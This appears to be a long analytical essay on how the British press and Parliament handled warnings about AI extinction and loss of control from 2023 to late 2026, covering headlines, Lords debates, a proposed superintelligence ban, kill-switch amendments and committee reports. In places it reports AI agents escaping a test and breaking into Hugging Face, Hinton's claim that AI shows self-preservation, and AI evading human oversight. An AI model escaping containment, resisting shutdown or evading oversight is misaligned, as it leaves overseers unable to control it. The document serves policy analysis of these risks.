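The popular press took its headlines from Musk. The Daily Star's *MUSK AI TO MAKE HUMANS XTINCT* (2023) reported that he thought AI "more dangerous than a nuclear bomb". City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity* quoted an interview he gave to the PA news agency, and the *Star*'s wording is similar enough that it probably used the same interview. When several outlets run the same warning on the same day, they may all be following a single editorial decision by PA.

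Musk's theory of how extinction would happen was also unusual. LBC's *Elon Musk* reported that he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the biggest danger was that people who want humanity to die out would pass that goal on to an AI. Researchers who worry about alignment mostly fear instead that well-meaning developers will fail to control what they have made.

The *Guardian* and Channel 4 focused on governments. Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, reported the Bletchley declaration and the countries' plan to work together on safety research. Channel 4 News, in *AI safety summit* (2023), accepted that the threat was "potentially existential" and asked whether governments were doing enough. It hedged, though, saying the risk could "in theory" prove catastrophic.

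As the government's summit on catastrophic risk ended, some of the most prominent coverage turned to work. On the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Musk on stage, and Musk said that there would come a point where nobody needed a job. *The Times* and the *Telegraph* both had this on their front pages the next morning, according to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* for 3 November.

The papers also described the summit's main remedy differently. According to the BBC's summary, *The Times* reported a deal for governments and spy agencies to vet new models "before they are allowed to be used", which sounds like a power to block a release. The *Guardian* reported that Sunak was "forced to defend" the deal because it was voluntary, which would have given readers a more accurate idea of what the government could do.

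Journalists made fun of the interview, and The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* collected some of their reactions. Sam Coates of Sky News called it "one of the maddest events I've ever covered", the *Guardian* compared Sunak to an "eager chatshow host", and Matt Chorley of *The Times* compared him to the television presenter Gloria Hunniford. The jokes were about the prime minister's deference to a billionaire and had little to do with whether AI is dangerous, but mocking Sunak may also have made the subject seem less serious.

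### December 2025: more than 100 parliamentarians

Two years later, extinction was secondary in a story about regulation. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that over 100 parliamentarians wanted tighter control of powerful AI. Although the headline mentioned MPs, the politicians the article named as backing the campaign were peers: former defence secretary Des Browne, former environment minister Zac Goldsmith and former AI minister Jonathan Berry. Berry wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require very powerful models to undergo tests and have off switches.

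City AM named ControlAI as the organiser and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of its backers, and quoted ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. The only scientist in the article was Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who said humanity might have to choose by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Coverage in 2023 had centred on scientists, but this article used Kaplan's comments as background to a campaign.

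The article included nobody who thought superintelligence impossible or the fear of it silly. The opposing view came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which insisted that existing rules covered AI. City AM showed some scepticism of its own by using the subheading "Calls for red tape" and ending with firms that were saving money through AI. One would expect this from a paper for people who work in finance.

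### July to November 2026: break-ins and warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face gave journalists an event to report, when previously they had only had predictions. The *Mail* interviewed a cybersecurity specialist, James Knight, according to RTVI's Russian report *На Западе предсказали рождение способного "взломать" целую страну ИИ через 25 лет*. He expected that within 25 years AI would be able to hack thousands of companies in a day and paralyse whole countries, though the 25-year figure may have been garbled in translation. Knight was describing a disaster for computer networks, and he recommended stronger logins and better-staffed security teams. He also doubted OpenAI's assurance that it had isolated the models, because isolated models could not have reached the internet.

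Officials also commented on the incidents. In an August statement, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and businesses on hacking, called them "a serious reminder of the risks". He asked for safeguards and real-time oversight but didn't mention extinction. Around the start of September, the BBC reported that peers wanted a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* relayed the BBC's account but opened by mocking Sam Altman's "fear-based marketing".

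Coxon's resignation brought extinction back into the headlines. The headline of LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) warned that "AI could wipe out human race 'by the end of the decade'". Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could. The headline presented this as his own prediction, though the article reported it accurately. LBC cited Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, in support. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, for the same purpose.

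LBC described self-improvement as an AI agent finding and fixing faults in its own code without human help. That description sounds like routine maintenance and leaves out the rapid growth in capability that frightened Coxon.

He sounded both more urgent and more careful in interviews. He told WIRED that he had heard the phrase "crunch time" from colleagues, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* quoted his prediction on the BBC's *Newsnight* of a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in the following year, some extremely severe, with self-replicating AI worms or agents loose on the internet. This prediction is much easier to check than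 one about extinction, since it should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether he was right.

On 17 September the King spoke to technology executives in Scotland about the existential dangers of AI "falling into the wrong hands", which is a warning about misuse. LBC's *King Charles warns of 'existential dangers' of AI* and Reuters' *King Charles warns AI leaders of existential risks* both left that qualification out of the headline. But the difference between the headlines and the speech is smaller than it seems, because he also asked the executives for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls".

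LBC's report also included an interview that Geoffrey Hinton had given to its presenter Andrew Marr. Hinton said AI already had subjective experiences and appeared to have developed self-preservation. As in the *Mail* in 2023, a story about danger had become partly about machine consciousness, although a system needn't be conscious to be dangerous. The page linked to an item in which Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, told LBC News that AI "won't destroy humanity".

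Campaigners could also speak to the public directly. The week after Coxon resigned, LBC published an opinion piece by Miotti that used the resignation to argue for a ban on superintelligence. The introduction called him an "AI safety expert" without naming ControlAI, which he first mentioned more than halfway through. At the end, LBC gave his position at ControlAI and said the views were his, not its own. The piece repeatedly discusses American security and politicians, so he was probably writing partly for American readers.

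By late November the prime minister was the main source. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quoted his call for nations to "draw a line in the sand" and cited figures from the AI Security Institute. Its critic was Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company and wanted Britain to make transparency a condition of operating in the country. IBTimes UK reported the institute's admission that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress.

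### Who spoke and who doubted

The table compares eight of the reports.

| Date | Outlet | Headline | Main voices | Remedy mentioned | How doubt appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | BBC | "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" | Company heads, scientists | "Guardrails"; perhaps an international agency | Early, with three named sceptics |
| May 2023 | Allen, *Daily Mail* | "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'" | Company heads, scientists | Regulation, still under discussion | Two academics at the end |
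| November 2023 | Stacey and Milmo, *Guardian* | "World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk" | Governments | Joint safety research | Clegg, in the previous day's paper |
| November 2023 | Channel 4 News | "AI safety summit: how can the world avoid a tech catastrophe?" | Summit guests | International agreement | "In theory" |
| December 2025 | City AM | "MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags" | Peers, ControlAI | Binding rules, tests, off switches | Government says AI is already regulated |
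| September 2026 | LBC | "AI could wipe out human race" (part of a longer headline) | Researcher who resigned, Anthropic colleague | Stricter oversight | Coxon denies a marketing stunt |
| September 2026 | LBC | "King Charles warns of 'existential dangers' of AI" | The King, Hinton | "Sufficient means of control" | A link to another item |
| December 2026 | ITPro | "AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns" | Prime minister, AISI | International agreement | Critic wants stronger rules |

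The main speakers changed from scientists and company heads in 2023 to peers and campaigners in 2025, and then to company employees, the King and the prime minister in 2026. The earlier speakers continued to appear. Hinton features at both the start and the end of the period, and in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, one of the company heads who signed the 2023 statement, called the AI break-ins "early warning shots", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*. But a chief executive who warns about his own product invites suspicion, which employees like Coxon were better placed to answer. The King and the prime minister brought the authority of their offices, though neither has special knowledge of AI and both were passing on what experts had told them.

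The doubts reported in the coverage changed more than the speakers did. In 2023 reporters looked for someone who thought extinction unrealistic. By the autumn of 2026 the critics they quoted more often thought the government's response too weak. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned in October that a serious cyberattack was "likely, if not inevitable", ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. She objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

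This is partly reasonable, since it would have been odd to keep asking whether agents could escape a test after the break-ins. But the break-ins didn't settle whether AI could kill everyone, and reporters who stop looking for sceptics about hacking may also stop looking for them when they cover extinction.

### Does the coverage repeat company hype?

Many critics think that reporters who repeat warnings about extinction help AI companies advertise, because the warnings imply that the companies' products are very powerful. After the Bletchley summit, Peta Masters, a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), was concerned that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming. In comments published by the University of Oxford, another academic said that "hype is harmful"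 and wanted to stop technology giants from capturing the debate, but still called the summit a good start.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 gave this some support. TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised models as too dangerous for general release while supplying them to selected organisations. This was good publicity, though it may also have been a responsible way to release them.

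The word "rogue" raises a related problem. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called it "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Saying that an agent went rogue, rather than that a company ran a hacking test without a secure barrier, shifts attention from the company to the agent. It also makes the AI sound more impressive and its developer less careless, whether or not the reporter means it to.

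Coxon answered that public statements understate what people inside the companies believe. He wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. The hype theory does not easily explain his resignation or Hubinger's public agreement, because a marketing department would be unlikely to choose either message.

City AM quoted another answer from Miotti, who said that companies, including some that say AI could destroy humanity, were lobbying against regulation. If so, they can't be spreading fear simply to get regulated. But they could still want mild rules that suit them while opposing strict ones, so his point weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it.

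Playing down danger can also be good for business. Clegg warned against early regulation while working for a company it would have affected. A journalist who distrusts Altman's warnings because of his financial interest should distrust Clegg's reassurances for the same reason, as the *Telegraph* did in its editorial.

### Does it give fringe fears too much room?

Other critics blame a movement more than the companies. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that two overlapping communities brought extinction into the news: the rationalists, who study how to reason better and mostly gather online, and effective altruists, who try to direct money where it does the most good. Their wealthy donors paid for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. The article criticises reporters for quoting these organisations without mentioning the movements or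 the money, so readers can't judge where a warning comes from.

Editors may also have a commercial reason to print frightening articles about AI, though the evidence is anecdotal. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* said in 2023 that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Ian Hogarth said that his *Financial Times* essay on slowing the race to "God-like AI" was the most read story on the paper's website that day. Freethink reported that only 13% of the British headlines in one analysis from early 2023 concerned helpful or positive uses of AI. The other 87% covered many subjects, so the figure suggests that positive stories were scarce more than that stories about extinction were common.

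Freethink asks reporters to answer three questions whenever they print a warning about AI out of control: who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. The later examples answer more of these questions than the earlier ones. Neither Allen nor the BBC told readers in May 2023 who funded the Center for AI Safety. City AM named one of ControlAI's backers in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal*'s profile of Coxon, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, went further, reporting that he had spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists, that non-profit researchers quickly amplified his warning, and that some of their groups' funders have links to effective altruism.

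According to the same profile, some of Coxon's critics think his exit was part of a coordinated plot, promoted by some effective altruists, to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. His account could be true even if he had a good deal of help spreading the message, and the profile gives no evidence of a plot behind his decision to leave.

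Disclosing funders is a sensible rule, and it should apply to the optimists too. But readers can't judge whether a warning is true from who funded it, and who organised the statement Hinton signed has no bearing on how good his reasons are. Freethink partly accepts this, since it asks journalists to put warnings in context without denouncing them all. But it also calls the coverage "mass hysteria", so it is unclear what sort of warning it would consider worth a front page.

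Several of the journalists Freethink interviewed defended negative coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said there was "no accountability in congratulating a company" for its AI. Karen Hao, who has reported on AI for the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic*, thought long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones. Similarly, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had told the BBC in 2023 that work on today's problems could help with later risks.

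Fear of extinction became harder to call fringe over time, but the label was already doubtful in May 2023, when the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Plenty of experts disagreed with them, and Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* reported that some participants at Bletchley openly worried that "doomers" would dominate. By the end of 2026 a prime minister was warning MPs about losing control of AI, and editors had to cover that. They could still have told readers more often that losing control of an AI system is not the same as everyone dying.

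## What parliamentarians have said and proposed

Peers had been debating the loss of human control over AI for almost a year before Burnham raised it with MPs in November 2026. This may show less support than it seems to, because parliamentarians can back a cause with very different levels of commitment. A speech takes a few minutes and binds nobody. Signing a statement means endorsing words that a campaign group may have written. A member who formally proposes a bill or amendment has to specify what the law would be, which gives opponents something to attack. A government commitment matters most, since ministers control most of Parliament's time, but it can still go unfulfilled, as Labour's 2024 promise of binding regulation has so far.

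### From opportunity to security

In 2023 the government's main message about AI was economic. Its white paper that March called its approach "pro-innovation", and the government dealt with extreme risks mostly through the Bletchley Park summit and the new testing institute. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, said in a January 2026 debate that his party had wanted Britain to become "an AI superpower with thorough safety rules" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, a website that republishes Hansard). He was defending the party's record, but his summary fits the policy of the time. The Commons science committee also raised existential risk in August 2023, listing it last among twelve challenges in governing AI.

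Discussion of AI risk gradually adopted the language of security. An early sign came in February 2025, when AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones later said this muddled two distinct concepts. That autumn Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". On 3 December Narayan wrote, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

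A week later MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where they can question a minister but can't pass laws. Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He spoke of breakthroughs in science and medicine before the threats, and most parliamentarians who have since warned about superintelligence have also started with the benefits.

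### The debate on MI5's warning

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, based a short debate on McCallum's words. He asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent anyone developing it in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it. He thought there might be only about five years to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), feared there might be fewer.

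Of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister, only Fairfax and Zac Goldsmith explicitly asked for a prohibition. Several others worried about a different kind of control. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, feared that Britain would come to depend on American companies whose systems it could not inspect or stop using, and cited a £240 million defence contract awarded to Palantir that week. She thought AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, not because it suddenly became clever. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about human-level AI and talked about what happens to services that rely on AI when the electricity fails, as it had for 45,000 households in Berlin a few days earlier.

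Those who did agree with him relied heavily on quotations from the heads of AI companies. Cass dropped some of hers because earlier speakers had already used them. The quotations show that people inside the industry share the fear, but they don't explain why it is justified, and speakers repeated some of them inaccurately. Fairfax said that Amodei put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10–25%, but Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which could happen without killing everyone.

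Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry to decide what AI should do, since AISI only studies what AI can do. Her model was the inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research led by the philosopher Mary Warnock in the early 1980s. It proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive for research beyond 14 days, when they could then do so for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted about 40 years.

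The example shows that Britain can set a limit before a technology reaches it. A limit on superintelligence would be harder to apply, because a laboratory can count 14 days but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, said that governments and companies also lack a shared definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks.

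Lord Leong, replying for the government, granted none of Fairfax's three requests and did not use the word "extinction". He said McCallum's warning was about responsibility and not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He also said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He argued mainly that AI is a general-purpose technology, so existing regulators should usually deal with it at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator would handle AI in hospitals.

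Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. It was a good question, because a model that escapes during a company's own test has not reached the point of use. Leong replied that the government was still working out at what level to regulate. He personally thought it would be very difficult to write one bill that covered everything.

### Would a moratorium work?

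Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the two debates, he and three other peers thanked ControlAI for its help. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister wanted a moratorium or prohibition, and four opposed one or thought it couldn't work. The other, the Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under Donald Trump would probably stand in the way.

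The opponents did not deny the danger. Lord Markham, for the Conservative front bench, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%. He objected that nuclear weapons have spread even though they need enormous, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret. He argued that if the West restricted itself, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first and win everything.

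Part of this doesn't answer Hunt, because he had asked about an international moratorium and Markham was attacking a one-sided one. But an international agreement that nobody can verify might become one-sided in practice, so it matters whether countries could hide a project. Goldsmith had suggested in the earlier debate that they would struggle to. The most advanced systems need special chips, which only a scarce supply of machines can make and which developers install in massive data centres. He seems closer to the truth about today's frontier AI, but Markham's objection will become stronger if researchers learn to get the same results from far fewer chips.

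Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, also thought a moratorium unenforceable. He used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1 (an unskilled human) to level 5 (better than every human), with separate ratings for narrow and general AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 in its narrow field, while general AI was still at level 1. He wanted the government to concentrate on general AI's move to level 2 and to consult on giving AISI a legal right to test models. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, preferred measured regulation alongside countries such as South Korea, because stopping development would delay new medicines and sources of energy. The Labour peer Lord Stevenson asked the minister to confirm that she had no plan to suppress superintelligence, and doubted that Ofcom, the regulator for online services, could cope with it.

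Supporters answered with examples of past international agreements. Hunt pointed to nuclear arms control in the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and said every country signed it within two years, though in fact it was not universally ratified until 2009. The treaty still shows that rivals can cooperate, but industry could replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job. A ban on superintelligence would lack that advantage, and a government that gives up superintelligence may believe it is giving up cures for diseases and a military lead.

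Hunt and Baroness Foster, who sits without a party, also mentioned that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. His statement is some evidence that the industry would accept a treaty, but it committed him to very little.

In her reply, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said the government was prepared to take further action but could not speculate about legislation, and she closed by describing AI as a "driver of national renewal". She did not mention a moratorium. Tarassenko wanted a consultation and had hoped for a date, but she did not give one.

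### Ministers between February and July

Ministers' language did not move steadily from opportunity to danger. According to Westminster Brief, which carries Hansard, a minister told peers three days before Hunt's debate that AISI was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, which the minister called one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence. On 3 February, in an exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament, Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security.

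By May the emphasis was back on growth. In a Commons exchange on 20 May, which Westminster Brief also carries, an MP asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" She said she was concerned that Britain might lose its most important economic opportunity in a generation. The minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan and that Britain was "firing on all cylinders". In the Lords on 4 June the Conservative Lord Holmes called for a general AI bill, which someone could support without having any view on extinction. He did so on behalf of citizens, creatives, consumers, innovators and investors, according to Parallel Parliament.

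On 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a minister told peers that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although the January debates had put loss of control on the record, the government still did not talk about AI mainly in those terms.

### An emergency switch

Meanwhile a few parliamentarians had tried to change a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. At its second reading in the Commons, the Conservative Oliver Dowden, a former deputy prime minister, warned of cyberattacks by AI agents and said Britain might be "in the foothills" of that risk. Written evidence published by UK Parliament quotes him in support of a modest change that would require companies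 reporting an incident to say whether machine learning was involved, so that AISI could look for patterns.

In the spring of 2026, Sobel proposed a far stronger measure. His amendment, NC12 (new clause 12), would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have had to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, they could not have resumed until they had reduced the risk and set up monitoring.

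Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Labour's John McDonnell and Dawn Butler, and the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Desmond Swayne. The government did not endorse it. The bill evidently reached the Lords without the new power, since peers later tried to add much the same one.

Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the Lords version as a "last resort" power that could extend to closing premises. By late September the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy, had rejected it, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking domestic access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

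This is true, but supporters had not claimed otherwise. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued that the power would help if somebody used British data centres to mount an attack or develop superintelligence. An off switch in Britain makes sense for those cases, but it would have been little use against an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if the agents were running on servers in another country. The question is therefore whether a switch that works only on systems in Britain is worth installing and rehearsing.

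It is unclear what formally happened to the Lords version, as news reports up to early December mention no vote on it. The cyber bill was still before Parliament on 1 December, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said the government would pass it and table its own amendment. That amendment promises a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services, and has nothing to do with shutting down AI.

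### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel went further on 8 September by proposing a bill to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to make the case for a new law. According to Breese, no country yet has a law specifically on superintelligence.

His speech was mainly about sovereignty. He said superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command and capable of seizing critical infrastructure. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also quotes him as saying "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Writing for PoliticsHome in July, Sobel had already called superintelligence a national security threat that must be a government priority.

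Presenting the bill this way lets people vote for it even if they think extinction is far-fetched, as long as they don't want an uncontrollable hacking system in a British data centre. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this change in presentation matters more than whether the ban passes, because governments accept higher economic costs for security than for technology policy. That is plausible as a general rule, but by October the British government had accepted the security argument without agreeing to a new law.

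ControlAI published the text the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The details below come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the version Sobel introduced.

The authorities named in the draft's security-based definition of superintelligence are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition creates an obvious difficulty, because nobody can safely find out whether a system could defeat the army by building it and seeing what happens. The draft therefore concentrates on three kinds of "precursor":

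| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, and anything ministers add | Regulated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
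| Accelerants | Automated AI research | A criminal offence to pursue it intentionally |

Developing superintelligence intentionally would be a crime, and so would working with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. The prohibitions would also apply to the government.

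The ban on automated research would have the widest effect. A London company might ask an AI agent to find a better way of training its customer service model, and let it choose and run the experiments over a weekend. If nobody approved the agent's methods before each stage, the project could arguably break the law, even though the finished model would only handle refunds. The maximum sentence would be the same as for building superintelligence. Ministers might narrow the ban when they wrote the detailed regulations. The draft requires precautions on dangerous skills to be proportionate to the risk, but it does not apply that requirement to the ban on automated research.

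Drawing the line early makes sense if self-improvement is what makes AI hard to control, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But the draft would cover much more than superintelligence, so MPs who supported a ban on superintelligence in principle might still object to it.

The bill's stated purposes also include "demonstrable progress" towards an international agreement, and Pinsent Masons reports that the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. A court could probably tell whether ministers had tried, but no British law can make other countries agree.

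The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, which is a weaker commitment than a plan to legislate.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading for 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. They almost certainly did not approve it, because a vote to ban superintelligence would have been major news, and coverage of Burnham's warning two and a half weeks later does not mention one. If MPs ran out of time, Sobel could probably name a later Friday for the debate.

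### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September, three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The letter, which ControlAI published, called for "a coalition of the willing" against a threat to national and international security. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party (SNP) politicians among the signatories. They included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

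The letter's signatories were impressive, but they made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. They endorsed a particular bill, which went further than parliamentarians who only say that AI needs regulation. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote separately to Burnham and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". According to Mondaq, he argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine. This is a useful answer to the accusation that the warnings are hype. If the companies are telling the truth, the danger needs a response, and if they are frightening people to win business, governments have a different reason not to leave the matter to them, though the two cases may need different responses.

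### What the committees recommended

Two select committees then called for legislation. A committee report is better evidence of considered support than a letter, because the members have usually heard witnesses and agreed a text.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill to deal with the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Mondaq quotes Sobel in connection with the report as saying that no country, including Britain, has adequate AI laws and regulation. Extinction dominated the news that week, but the committee started from human rights, which is closer to the worries about discrimination and surveillance than to MI5's warning.

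In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*. As its title suggests, the report tried to combine the older argument about opportunity with the newer one about control. The committee calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. The report also cited former employees of AI companies, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

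According to SCL, an association for technology lawyers, the committee found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The right-hand column below gives the committee's most relevant recommendation for each.

| Weakness | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers decide which risks society should accept, with technical evidence from AISI |
| No legal power to access models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
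| No independent check on developers' safety claims | A new regulator that can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and use inside companies | Power to pause high-risk training and tests |
| No compulsory safety assessment before release | Power to delay or prohibit release |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Mandatory reporting |
| No power to halt unsafe development | Power to suspend services when nobody can control the risk |
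| Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall | International cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The proposal is milder than Sobel's bill in that it would not ban a category of AI outright. It could still stop a dangerous project, and it would cover many ordinary failures that the bill would not. It also addresses the weakness in the government's reliance on AISI. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety standard and judges whether its models meet it.

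A British regulator would have had limited power over the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI is an American company. The regulator would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and over any company that wants to sell its models in Britain.

Timing is a bigger problem. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to begin before late 2027. Even if ministers accept everything the committee proposed, a new regulator could easily be two years away, and some of the people warning about AI expect the most dangerous developments before then.

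### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He relied on a letter from AISI, which he had asked the institute to publish that afternoon. AISI wrote that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It added that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with "potentially significant consequences for harm".

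Burnham was warning about loss of control, and none of the published quotations warns of extinction. He spoke of "significant harm", according to Associated Press (2026). He said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. Fairfax had asked the government in January to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, and Burnham had still not done so. But he had gone much further than Leong and Lloyd, who had discussed loss of control as something for AISI to study. He called it a tipping point that the world was already approaching.

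The Straits Times reports that Burnham also found it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he became prime minister in July. This is only an experienced politician's impression, but it suggests that he attributed the change more to recent months than to Parliament's debates at the start of the year.

His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree to in November 2027. It has four principles. People must be able to make AI do what they want and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI must be used for good purposes, such as medicine, and kept from bad actors.

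The second and third principles closely resemble what the select committee wanted to put into British law, but Burnham instead asked companies to cooperate and other governments to agree. The committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. But the only legislation in Downing Street's announcement was the existing cyber bill.

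He made firmer commitments on other matters. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. The Budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though Downing Street did not say how it would be divided. None of this gives AISI the right to see a model if its developer refuses access.

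The compact also needs the agreement of the United States, or at least the participation of American companies. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Neville-Jones had predicted this obstacle in January. A G20 agreement could be useful without the United States, for example if other countries required companies selling to them to meet its standards, but it would be far from the universal treaty that supporters of a moratorium had in mind.

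### Who supported what

The table puts each step into one of the grades described at the start, with committee reports as a separate grade.

| Step in 2026 | Grade | Known support | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| January debates | Speeches | 20 peers spoke, excluding ministers; fewer than half called for a ban or moratorium | Ministers promised no new law |
| NC12 | Tabled text | 11 MPs | Not in the bill the Lords received |
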